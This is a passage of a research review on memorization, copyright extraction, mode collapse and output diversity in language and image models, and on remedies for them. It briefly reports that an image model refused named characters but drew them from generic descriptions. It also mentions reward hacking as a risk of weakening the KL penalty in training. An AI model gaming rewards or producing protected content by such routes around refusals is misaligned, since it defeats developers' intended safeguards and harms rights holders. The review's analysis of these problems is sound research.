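Two months later, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) described tests of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 after fine-tuning them to expand plot summaries into full passages. Given summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books kept out of the fine-tuning, the models reportedly reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, with unbroken runs of more than 460 words.

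Models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other writers. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect, while machine-written stories had much less. Liu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on real books restores access to text the model memorized in pretraining, which post-training hides but doesn't remove.

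In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), A. Feder Cooper, a lead researcher on the study of open models, objects that the headline figure counts any run of five words that matches the book. It also pools all the matches from about 100 times as much generated text as each book contains. If "two cups on the table" appeared in one output and six times in the book, all six places would count as memorized.

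Cooper's second objection is that the prompts may have leaked the text. Each prompt's summary was about half as long as the original passage and kept its names and order of events. Liu and colleagues discarded matches that repeated five words in a row from the summary, but a model can rearrange words from a summary into a sentence that matches the book by chance. If a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a good writer might well produce "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having read the original.

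Liu and colleagues did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would be the obvious way to measure both problems. Cooper nevertheless accepts the longest runs as genuine extraction, because neither chance nor a summary could plausibly produce hundreds of consecutive matching words.

A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* contains partial answers, though it doesn't cite Cooper's note. It separates the matches by length, which shows how the two measures differ. The table's last row covers all books tested after fine-tuning on another author, and its final figure is calculated from the reported averages.

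| Book and model | Coverage by runs of 5 or more words | Share of the book in runs of 50 or more words |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| Average | 48.5% | About 3% |

The revision also estimates the coverage expected by chance. When Liu and colleagues compared a book with text the models wrote from summaries of a different book, coverage still averaged 11 percent. The true chance figure could be higher, because those summaries gave the models no information about the book being scored. In another new test, the researchers found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with the original passage and the longest run the model reproduced. But that test leaves out short runs, which were Cooper's concern.

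Fine-tuning makes models reproduce long stretches of some popular books, including most of *Coraline*. For the average book, though, coverage is a poor measure of how much a model has memorized. Cooper also doubts that the results show a threat to book sales. The fragments come out of order and mixed with other text, and anyone reassembling them would need the book. By Cooper's estimate, generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost more than $11,000.

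The experiment also offers some evidence of how models retrieve stored text. Of the reproduced runs longer than 20 words, 14 to 40 percent, depending on the model, came from a different part of the book than the summary described. These passages tended to resemble the summary in meaning. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. This looks like an exemplar model in which a strongly stored item is retrieved whenever the request is close enough to it. Something similar may happen with characters.

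### Characters and famous images

Copying text and giving typical answers are usually separate problems. A chatbot can give a typical answer, such as comparing time to a river, without copying anyone in particular. If it recites *Coraline*, it is reproducing a specific book rather than writing a typical children's story. The two problems can overlap with characters, because the typical answer may be a character that somebody else owns.

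Copyright can protect a character as well as particular pictures of it, so a new drawing of Snoopy may infringe even if it matches no existing drawing. Popular characters also appear many times in training data, with the same features in different scenes. The general pattern in those pictures is the protected character itself. The legal scholar Matthew Sag calls this the "Snoopy problem". It weakens the defense developers often give for training, that models learn general patterns and not particular works.

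Users can get such characters without naming them. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) found that two generic keywords associated with a character can be enough. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused requests that named Mario or Batman, but drew both from descriptions. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) tested a method for preventing this in three other image models, using descriptions of about 50 words.

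The short prompts are better evidence than the long ones that models favour famous characters, because a 50-word description of Batman fits few other characters. But even a short prompt can be almost as specific as a name. Someone who asks for a plumber from a video game may well want Mario, and most people would probably draw him too. As with the metaphors about time, we need a human baseline to know how much of this tendency is peculiar to models.

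Whether a generated picture copies one example or abstracts from thousands depends partly on the category it is compared with. Mario is a standard example of a video game plumber, as the Golden Gate Bridge is of a bridge, so a model that draws Mario when asked for such a plumber has reproduced a single example. Compared with other pictures of Mario, though, the output may be new, with a pose and background that no training image shares. A model can therefore give the most predictable answer to a request and still pass a test for copied images.

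For a famous painting, copying and abstracting give almost the same result. Nearly all reproductions of the Mona Lisa show the same face in the same pose, so their average is close to the painting. A model that stored every reproduction and a model that stored only the average would both return the Mona Lisa.

Pictures of Snoopy vary much more, and averaging them pixel by pixel would give a blur. To draw a clear Snoopy in a new scene, a model needs either a general representation of the character or a way to combine pieces of different pictures. Kamb and Ganguli found that small convolutional networks build new images by combining patches of their training images.

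Researchers can't tell which of these happened just by recognizing the character in an output. They would also have to compare the output with the nearest training images, as Bonnaire and colleagues did with faces. A stronger test would be to train a model on many different pictures of an invented character, using each picture once, and then ask for the character in a pose that none of them shows. If the model drew the character correctly, that would be good evidence of abstraction.

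### What courts have decided

Courts have reached different conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights organization, a German court found that text memorized in a model and outputs that reproduce it can both be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

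In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion did not infringe copyright in the UK, reasoning that the model doesn't store its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that the court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence of copies in the weights. Such evidence would be easier to produce for a song lyric that a model reproduces verbatim than for a new drawing of Snoopy, because a model might make the drawing without having stored any one picture.

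In the United States, two courts ruled in 2025 that training language models on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. Both courts noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models reproduced substantial parts of their books. One of those authors, Richard Kadrey, wrote *Sandman Slim*, which Llama 3.1 70B had barely memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that claims about memorization are poorly suited to class actions because each author would need evidence about a particular book and model.

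## Can one mechanism explain memorization, mode collapse and lost diversity?

A model may recite a novel, always suggest the same metaphor, or vary less than people do. In each case it gives too much probability to some outputs, so all three might have the same cause. Four possible causes have some support: the model may learn items according to how often they occur, sampling or tuning may sharpen its distribution, stable states may attract its outputs, or it may have trained on other models' outputs. The table shows what we would expect if each cause acted alone.

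| Candidate | Copying of training data | Mode collapse | Output diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning weighted by frequency | Highest for text with many copies | Only where one answer dominates the data | About the same as in the data |
| Sharpening | Rises if the copied passage was already the likeliest output | Grows around the likeliest output | Falls |
| Attraction to stable states | Rises if training examples are stable states | Many starting points lead to the same output | Depends on the number of stable states |
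| Training on model outputs | Newer models copy older models' outputs | Builds up over several rounds | Falls in each round |

### Learning weighted by frequency

Frequency in the training data best explains which text a model copies. Barmina and colleagues found that base models mostly copy heavily duplicated text when given no prompt or only a common word such as "The". By one measure of near-verbatim overlap, OLMo 3 32B reproduced nearly three times as much text with no prompt as when continuing the openings of training documents.

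But a model that learned everything in exact proportion to how often it appeared would be as varied as its data. Kandpal and colleagues also found that repetition increases copying far more than proportionally, so proportional learning can't be the whole explanation.

Frequency can explain some of the variety lost in post-training, because fine-tuning examples from one or two teacher models may be alike. But it can't explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on one number when 1 and 2 earned the same reward. That training included no example answers, so neither number could have appeared more often.

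### Sharpening

In a simple case, sharpening looks like the common cause of all three. Suppose a prompt has one memorized continuation with probability 0.1 and 900 new ones with probability 0.001 each. If we sharpen the distribution by squaring each probability, the memorized passage gets 0.01 and the others get 0.000001 each, or 0.0009 in total. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the memorized passage has a probability of 0.01/0.0109, or about 92 percent. This single operation has made copying much more likely, created a dominant mode and lowered the effective number of continuations from about 630 to 2.3.

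This result depends on counting every wording as a separate output. If the 900 new continuations are different ways of telling the same story, that story starts with 90 percent of the probability. Squaring the story's total probability instead of each wording's gives 0.81 for the new story and 0.01 for the memorized passage, so the passage's share falls from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. A temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect if all the new continuations began with one word and the passage with another, because the software sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Diversity falls in both versions of the example, but copying rises in the first and falls in the second.

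Sharpening is also largely unnecessary for reciting a passage that a model has memorized well. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 99 percent will recite all of them about 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. Sharpening matters more for half-learned passages. If each token has a probability of 90 percent and there is only one alternative at each step, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the chance of a full recitation from 0.5 percent to 54 percent.

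In practice, such settings have little effect on copying. Aerni and colleagues found about as much of it at a temperature of 0.7 as at 0. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization* (2024) tested nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold, which should restore variety, reduced copying only modestly. A single token often had enough probability to reach the threshold alone, leaving no others to draw.

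Stories from post-trained models are also hard to explain with one mechanism. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that 16 stories from the Olmo 3 base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 dissimilar ones, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models, yet the tuned models' wording was much more varied. Sharpening over exact strings should have reduced both kinds of variety, while sharpening over ideas would explain the loss of ideas but not the more varied wording. During the Think models' reinforcement learning, the changes went the other way on most tasks, with the ideas becoming slightly more varied and the wording more uniform.

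#### Random rewards

Some of the best evidence for sharpening comes from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math, a language model trained for mathematics, which improved on standard benchmarks even when its rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that this training made the model retrieve answers it had memorized. During training, the model became more confident of the answers to MATH-500, a benchmark it had probably seen in pretraining, but worse at predicting the full text, including the questions. This did not happen on a newer benchmark that it had probably not seen, or with Llama and OLMo models.

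Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval to a few of the model's middle layers. They could raise or lower its scores on the benchmarks it had seen by strengthening or weakening selected neurons there. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the source of the gains, finding that only correct rewards produced consistent improvement on a new benchmark. If this is right, training that contained no information about the answers still made the model recite more of them, as sharpening predicts.

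However, memorized answers can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards can also help on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of OLMo 2, saved at nearby points in its training, and trained them on the same sets of responses with the same random rewards. The later version rose from 13.5 percent accuracy to 80 percent in its best run, but its average gain was 4.5 or 13.7 percentage points, depending on which version had written the responses. The earlier version gained only 0.6 or 2.9 points.

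These gains are compatible with sharpening if the training strengthened a skill the model already had instead of a stored answer. But sharpening doesn't explain why the same responses and rewards helped one version so much more than the other. Researchers also disagree about how random rewards could sharpen anything, since such rewards favour no answer on average. One proposal is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours responses that were already likely, but Mao and colleagues cite later work that disputes this.

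### Copying before and after preference tuning

If preference tuning mainly sharpened a model's existing distribution over texts, it should make well-memorized passages more likely. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) measured copying in Llama 3.1 8B and in two stages of Tulu 3, an assistant built from it. For web and book passages, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the model was given a passage's opening and reproduced at least about half of what came next. For creative writing, it gives the percentage of 11-word sequences that also appear in the Pile, a large public collection of text.

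| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages | 33.4 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Book passages | 16.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Creative writing | 17.3 | 15.0 | 8.7 |

Copying fell at both stages in all three tests. Part of the fall for web and book passages may have happened only because assistants learn to answer a text instead of continuing it. In the creative writing test, which avoids this problem, the last stage had the larger effect. For stories alone, the overlap rose from 17.3 to 19.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 7.5 percent after the last stage. The table may understate the effect of the last stage, because the separate scores for stories, poems and speeches after fine-tuning average 16.7 percent, not the 15.0 percent it lists.

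Since that stage combined DPO with reinforcement learning, the results don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. They do show that post-training can reduce copying, and Karouzos and colleagues found that a similar sequence of stages reduced variety in Olmo. Copying and variety therefore seem to fall together, although the evidence comes from different models.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, isolated the effect of RLHF more cleanly. They fine-tuned a small Gemini model on about 3,500 synthetic Python examples, and it memorized 319 of them. They then applied RLHF with a reward model that had not been trained on the examples. Only 43 to 47 percent of the 319 were still memorized afterwards, although the paper's abstract says that the majority were. They generated each completion by always taking the model's most likely token,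 so if RLHF had only sharpened the probabilities without changing the ranking of the tokens, all 319 would still have been memorized. Some of the lost examples may have changed only slightly, since a completion counted as memorized only if it differed from the original by at most about 10 percent.

Another test used invented file paths that resembled personal information. The fine-tuned model reproduced these in 54.8 percent of its completions. After RLHF with a strong penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, the rate was the same, but with the weakest penalty it fell to 12.6 percent. The theory of typicality bias predicts the opposite, because a weaker penalty should favour probable text more strongly. The result makes more sense if RLHF moves a model towards text that earns a high reward, since these paths did not earn one.

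Preference tuning can also make a model memorize new text. When Pappu and colleagues used the synthetic examples to train only the reward model, the tuned language model memorized 0.9 percent of them. Two Gemma models memorized 18.2 and 19.5 percent when tuned with IPO, a relative of DPO that trains directly on the preferred and rejected texts. The Gemini model memorized a similar 17.6 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. A reward model gives the language model only a score for each output, which contains far less information than the text.

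Chen and colleagues used preference tuning to reduce copying on purpose. They applied DPO to pairs of texts, with a paraphrase as the preferred text and a passage the model had memorized as the rejected one. In the base model, copying from books fell from 15.6 to 1.6 percent. They also trained a version of Tulu to copy or not depending on an instruction. When the instruction allowed copying, it recalled famous texts about as often as before (27.5 percent of the time, down from 28.0), so the tuning had not erased them. Cooper also accepts that further fine-tuning can bring out text that chatbots rarely reproduce. Post-training therefore seems to reduce regurgitation much more than memorization.

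### Attraction to stable states

In image models, sharpening and copying are more closely linked. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, studied prompts for which Stable Diffusion had memorized an image. With guidance from the start, the model produced the same memorized picture from different starting noise. When guidance began only after a certain point, the model produced a new picture that still matched the prompt. In one example with 50 denoising steps, starting guidance a single step later changed the output from the memorized picture to a new one.

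Jain and colleagues call the region before this point an attraction basin. Inside it, the noise estimates with and without the prompt were unusually far apart, so guidance, which exaggerates that difference, pushed strongly towards the stored image. For prompts without a memorized image, the difference stayed small throughout. Guidance can therefore cause both copying and loss of variety, but only if the model has stored an image that matches the prompt. For other prompts, it can make pictures more alike without causing copying.

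Stable states alone don't predict a loss of variety. A perfectly fitted diffusion model has one for every training image, yet its output is as varied as its data. The theory must also explain why one state attracts more starting points than another, such as because of duplicate images or strong guidance, before it can explain why a model produces one output more often than others. The idea is harder to apply to language models, because they add tokens in order and never revise them. Recitation is at best a loose parallel, in that each copied token can make the next one more certain.

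*A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar, 2026) presents a mathematical theory connecting memorization to collapse. In this theory, a generative model would eventually repeat a single output forever if its weights stopped changing. During training, the weights keep changing slowly, so the model repeats one output for a while and then switches to another. But the paper defines memorization as producing the same or similar outputs for long stretches of training, whether or not they match any training example. The theory therefore connects temporary repetition with permanent repetition but doesn't explain why models copy training data.

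### Training on model outputs

Training on the outputs of other models could also connect lost diversity to copying. Shumailov and colleagues introduced model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In their simplest case, a bell curve is fitted to data, then each new curve is fitted to samples from the previous one, until the variance shrinks to zero.

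That process can be very slow. If each curve takes its variance from the average squared distance of n samples from their mean, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. Halving it takes about 69 rounds with 100 samples and about 22,700 rounds with 32,768 samples.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, found a much faster change in diffusion models. They started with 1,024 to 32,768 small photographs from CIFAR-10. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch only on images generated by the previous model, keeping the number of images the same. They then measured the generalization score, which is the average distance between each new output and its nearest training image.

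With 32,768 photographs, the first models produced new images, but after several rounds they only copied their training data. With 1,024 photographs, copying began in the first round. The score fell almost exponentially, but more slowly for larger datasets. Shi and colleagues describe the change as a shift from generalization to memorization.

They attribute it to the falling entropy of the training data, which they estimated from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour. Over the rounds, the images gathered into many small clusters, although the overall range of the data stayed fairly stable. Across all rounds and dataset sizes, the logarithm of the generalization score had a correlation of 0.91 with entropy and a much weaker one with overall variance. A plausible explanation is that tightly clustered images contain less information, so a network of the same size can memorize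 them more easily.

However, part of this correlation comes from the measures themselves, because both depend on distances between neighbouring images. Suppose a model draws new images perfectly from the distribution behind its training data, without copying any. If that distribution becomes more clustered, the new images will be closer to the training images, so the generalization score will still fall. A better test would divide the score by the typical distance between neighbouring training images. Shi and colleagues also displayed outputs beside their nearest training images and identified the later ones as copies, so the claim doesn't rest on the score alone.

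The later models mostly copied images generated by earlier models. If the first model produced new images, a model ten rounds later could copy its training data exactly without reproducing any real photograph. Real photographs are more likely to be copied when the dataset is small, because the first model already copies them and later models can pass the copies on.

#### When real data remain available

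Developers rarely discard all their real data, so Shi and colleagues also tested a more realistic procedure. They kept the original photographs and every generated image, and randomly drew a fixed number from this growing pool for each round. By the eighth round, only about one in eight of the images drawn was real. The generalization score still fell, but the experiment lasted fewer than ten rounds, too few to show whether the score would have levelled off.

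There is less evidence on fresh data. Shi and colleagues trained one model on 32,768 real photographs, then added 10,000 of its outputs and 10,000 fresh photographs to the pool. A second model, trained on 40,000 images drawn at random from this pool, scored 30.8 on FID, compared with 28.0 for the first. FID measures how much generated images, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better. The second model's data would have included about 32,400 real photographs, nearly as many as the first model had, so the generated images may have made the results slightly worse. But they tested only one round and did not measure copying.

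Earlier studies disagree about how much real data helps. According to Shi and colleagues' review, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping all the earlier data stops errors from growing without limit. Alemohammad and colleagues argued that this only delays the decline, and that each round of training may need fresh real data.

Recursive training also can't start the problem, since the first model in a chain has to lose some variety before later models can inherit that loss. Shi and colleagues don't establish why entropy falls, but they suggest that limited sample sizes, training errors and sampling errors may be responsible. Sharpening can speed up the decline. When they used guidance to generate handwritten digits for each new round, the digits in each class soon became nearly identical, even at a modest guidance strength.

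### One cause or several

The case for a single cause is strongest in image models. Guidance makes their outputs more alike and can pull them towards memorized pictures. When successive models are trained on the outputs of earlier ones, variety falls and copying increases. Frequency and sharpening can also work together, because repetition can make an output likely and sharpening can then make it dominant.

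A supporter of this view could explain the results for language models too. Preference tuning may sharpen the distribution over kinds of answer, so that the typical reply of an assistant displaces both unusual replies and recited passages. The example with 900 continuations works this way when they all tell the same story. But if researchers can decide afterwards whether sharpening applied to strings, ideas or kinds of answer, the theory can explain a rise in copying as easily as a fall. To be testable, it has to specify in advance which of these is sharpened.

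The argument for several causes is that each problem can occur without the others. A perfectly fitted diffusion model copies everything but loses no variety. GX-Chen and colleagues' model collapsed onto one number even though it had no text to recite. Post-training reduced copying in Tulu, while comparable training made Olmo's answers less varied. RLHF also removed more than half of the memorized code examples in Pappu and colleagues' experiment, although the theory of preference tuning predicts that it concentrates probability.

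But two effects may share a cause even if one can occur without the other, because a second influence can offset one of them. Preference tuning might sharpen a model's distribution and also train it to stop continuing documents word for word. If the second effect were larger, copying would fall even though sharpening alone would have increased it.

Researchers could separate these influences by sharpening a base model without training it, which Karan and Du's sampler already does approximately for whole answers. They would reduce the variety of the base model's ideas to that of a preference-tuned version, then compare how much the two copy. If the sharpened model copied more than the original base model and the tuned model copied less, sharpening alone could not describe what tuning does. Until someone runs such a test, separate causes that sometimes reinforce one another better explain the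 behavior of language models, while a shared cause remains plausible for some of the copying and sameness in image models.

### What prototypes and exemplars add

Exemplar theory fits regurgitation almost by definition, since a recited passage is a stored instance. Calling the passage an exemplar only renames the finding. The theory adds more when it predicts what will trigger a recitation, as it does for the passage of *Midnight's Children* that many different plot summaries triggered.

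Prototypes explain lost diversity less well, because a prototype is the centre of a category and diversity is how widely outputs spread. A model that always returned the same outlier would have no more diversity than one that always returned the average member. Elias is not an average name for a fictional hero, and 1 is no more typical than 2 when a model has to choose between them at random, so calling these favourites prototypes would not explain them. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the images lost variety by gathering into many separate clusters, not by moving towards a common centre.

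Canonical exemplars such as the Golden Gate Bridge fall between a stored exemplar and an average in how specific they are. Image models have a similar intermediate case, which Jain and colleagues call template memorization, in which the output keeps the composition of one or more training images without reproducing them exactly.

Still, "canonical" describes an instance's place in human culture, and several mechanisms could lead a model to return it. Repetition in the training data could make it likely, judges could prefer it because it is familiar, or guidance could pull a picture towards it. To test whether typicality itself matters, researchers would need pairs of instances that appear equally often in the training data as members of a category, but where people rate one as more typical than the other. If a base model still favoured the more typical one, frequency alone would not explain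 the choice.

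## What restores variety, and does it change the risk of copying?

Remedies can test the explanations for lost variety. If a new prompt brings back a model's unusual answers, post-training can't have erased them. If changing the rewards brings them back, the rewards were probably part of the cause. These tests are imperfect, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause.

### Asking for several answers at once

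In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse to judges' preference for typical text, proposed the method as a remedy that needs no retraining.

They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to each kind of request, but that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is varied. A request for one joke gets the model's most typical joke, a request for five gets a typical list, and a request for jokes with probabilities should get something close to the distribution the model learned in pretraining. To test this, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, its probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large public collection of text. When asked simply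 to name a state, it kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas.

Poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as semantically diverse with verbalized sampling as with direct requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
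| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none of it for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 77.6 percent of the possible answers with verbalized sampling and 92.8 percent with the plain request, so asking for probabilities doesn't always help. Part of the benefit may come from the list itself, because a model writing its fifth joke has the first four in its context and can avoid repeating them.

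Verbalized sampling lowered the quality of creative writing in smaller models, but less so in larger ones. Versions that added reasoning or further rounds of requests improved quality in the larger models. The extra variety was also useful for training, in a test that didn't rely on an AI judge's ratings. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy was 32.8 percent before training. It fell to 30.6 percent with questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3 percent with questions from plain lists and 36.1 percent with verbalized sampling.

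Schaeffer and colleagues tried five simpler changes to the prompt, such as asking for an original metaphor or telling the model to avoid what most models would write. Each change usually raised diversity, as measured by embeddings, across 12 topics and 15 models. With the two strongest changes, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled. The researchers did not test whether quality suffered.

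### Repetition across conversations

Five varied answers are less useful if the same five come up in every conversation. To address this for character names, Mozo Quesada and colleagues had a model write a story with placeholders for the names, then suggest five sets of names with probabilities. This alone cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89 percent on average. In the strictest version, a program also counted the names and avoided any that already made up 2 percent of the model's characters. The chance of a match then fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percent, although the method used 3.3 times as many tokens. Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne don't count as a match in the 0.4 percent figure. When only first names are compared, the chance is 1.0 percent.

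Banning each model's 20 favourite names worked less well. Gemma 3 27B replaced Tiber with Hemlock, for example. The ban still lowered the overall chance of a match to about 1.6 percent, but it pushed models towards invented names. In English stories, the share of names found in a civil registry fell from 52 to 20 percent, compared with 44 percent for the strict counting method.

### Whether the alternatives were still in the model

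Zhang and colleagues tracked the diversity of the poems through the post-training of Tulu 3 70B. The base model's semantic diversity was 45.4 percent. After preference tuning, direct requests retained 23.8 percent of that diversity and verbalized sampling retained 66.8 percent, so many of the alternatives had survived post-training. The third that verbalized sampling did not recover may include real losses, but some of the base model's variety may also have been errors.

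Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights, because making Olmo's Think models skip their reasoning did not restore variety. Even if they are right, a prompt may still recover much of it. The weights determine how a model responds to every prompt, so post-training can change the default answer while a different prompt can still produce others. Making a model skip its reasoning is different from asking it for alternatives, so the result is little evidence about whether asking would work.

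Jiang and colleagues similarly argued that developers need to fix the problem in training, because min-p sampling had failed a test. Min-p discards tokens that are much less likely than the top one. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity, so its failure doesn't rule out other changes made when the model is used.

The success of verbalized sampling doesn't show that typicality bias caused the collapse. It could work equally well if small differences in reward or narrow fine-tuning data had caused it, as long as the model could still produce other answers. Some variety may also be lost before post-training. Wu and Farnia found in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) that OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo models produced less varied text than their training data contained in the same contexts.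 Their remedy generates several outputs and gives more weight to the unusual ones, so it can only use alternatives the model already produces.

### Changing the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy for reinforcement learning called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It raises the reward of good but unlikely answers by just enough to cancel the reference model's bias against them. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers, the one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives this reward:

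new reward = r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their old reward. If one correct answer starts out 15 times as likely as another, the rarer one gets a bonus of β × log 15, which is only 0.027 when β is 0.01. But under the formula for the best possible result of tuning, that bonus multiplies the rarer answer's relative probability by 15, making the two answers equally likely.

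In the experiment where a model had to produce 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to produce both about equally often, while nearly all the ordinary runs collapsed. This confirms that changing the reward can prevent collapse. It doesn't isolate one cause of collapse, because a bonus for rarity would also counteract the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which common answers gain probability faster.

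The gains were smaller for open-ended requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' requests and counted how many distinct answers it gave. The base model averaged 4.01, and ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this to 3.88. Two versions of MARA reached 4.14 and 4.62, and both scored higher on a separate reward model. However, their semantic diversity was about 0.19, no better than with ordinary training and below the base model's 0.22. This may be because MARA equalizes the probabilities of whole texts, so an idea that can be worded in a hundred good ways would still appear more often than one that can be worded in only two.

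*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which answers a model learns from. In ordinary DPO, the developer often trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. This method instead trains it to prefer the most unusual answer among those with good scores over the most common one among those with poor scores. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that its words are rare in the other answers, or that an AI judge finds it different. The developer also chooses how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as good.

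In a test of this, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The table shows the number of different values as a share of all valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

| Model | Different values | Outputs in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Diverse preference optimization | 54.1% | 99.8% |

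When the models listed five words for a story, the new method's lists were 74.6 percent more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4 percent lower on quality. With the same setting, full stories written from those words had only about 15 percent more distinct words than DPO's, and their quality was about 2 percent lower. These measures count words, and wording can become more varied while ideas become more alike, as happened in Olmo's stories.

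A developer could also weaken the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *SAGE* (2026) reports that this can help reasoning models find a wider range of solutions. But it often makes training unstable, lowers accuracy on the first attempt or leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without the penalty reversed a modest part of the narrowing caused by DPO.

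### Fine-tuning towards human variety

A model's output can have too much variety as well as too little. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on accepted human solutions to programming problems and compared how similar the programs were in structure. Before fine-tuning, two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, while two Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike. The ratio of model similarity to human similarity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios closer to 1, which increased variety in the Gemma models' programs and reduced it in the Qwen models'.

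Fine-tuning on too few examples can reduce variety. In survey experiments, Qwen3.5-2B's answers were about as varied as people's before fine-tuning. Early in fine-tuning, two of its answers to the US General Social Survey became 2.2 times as likely to match as two human answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical matching rate was within 10 percent of the human rate for every model and survey.

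Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the chance that two answers match can differ between the model and people. The difference is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so if the divergence is 0.01, the chances can differ by at most 0.1. This limit is loose when people rarely agree. If two people match 5 percent of the time, two answers from the model could still match 15 percent of the time.

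The method works best when developers have many answers from the population they want to imitate, as they do for surveys. For general assistants, Karouzos and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on answers from more teachers and in more styles, but they leave a direct test to future work.

### Preventing copies

Removing duplicates from the training data is the most common way to reduce copying. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two methods. One deletes strings of at least 50 tokens that appear more than once. The other compares compact fingerprints of whole documents, often using an algorithm called MinHash, and removes near-duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that either method cut memorized text in a model's output by about 90%.

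Deduplication helped the Pythia models less, lowering memorization only slightly, according to *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023). Pythia-12B had memorized 1.62 percent of its training sequences. The deduplicated versions were trained for one and a half passes over their smaller dataset, which may have offset some of the benefit.

Deduplication also misses many near-duplicates. If two copies of an article differ by one word in every 20, they share runs of only about 25 tokens, so a search for 50-token matches would miss them. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) argues that no method fast enough for huge datasets will find every duplicate, partly because reasonable definitions of a duplicate differ. In their work on counterfactual memorization, Zhang and colleagues examined web data from which approximate matching had removed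 about 3 percent of the documents. They could still easily find near-duplicates, and the most strongly memorized examples were mostly unaffected. Those examples tend to be unusual, so they would have few duplicates to remove.

Even perfect deduplication would leave parts that recur across different examples. It would have removed none of the artificial strings that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used, and it would keep a thousand different pictures of Snoopy.

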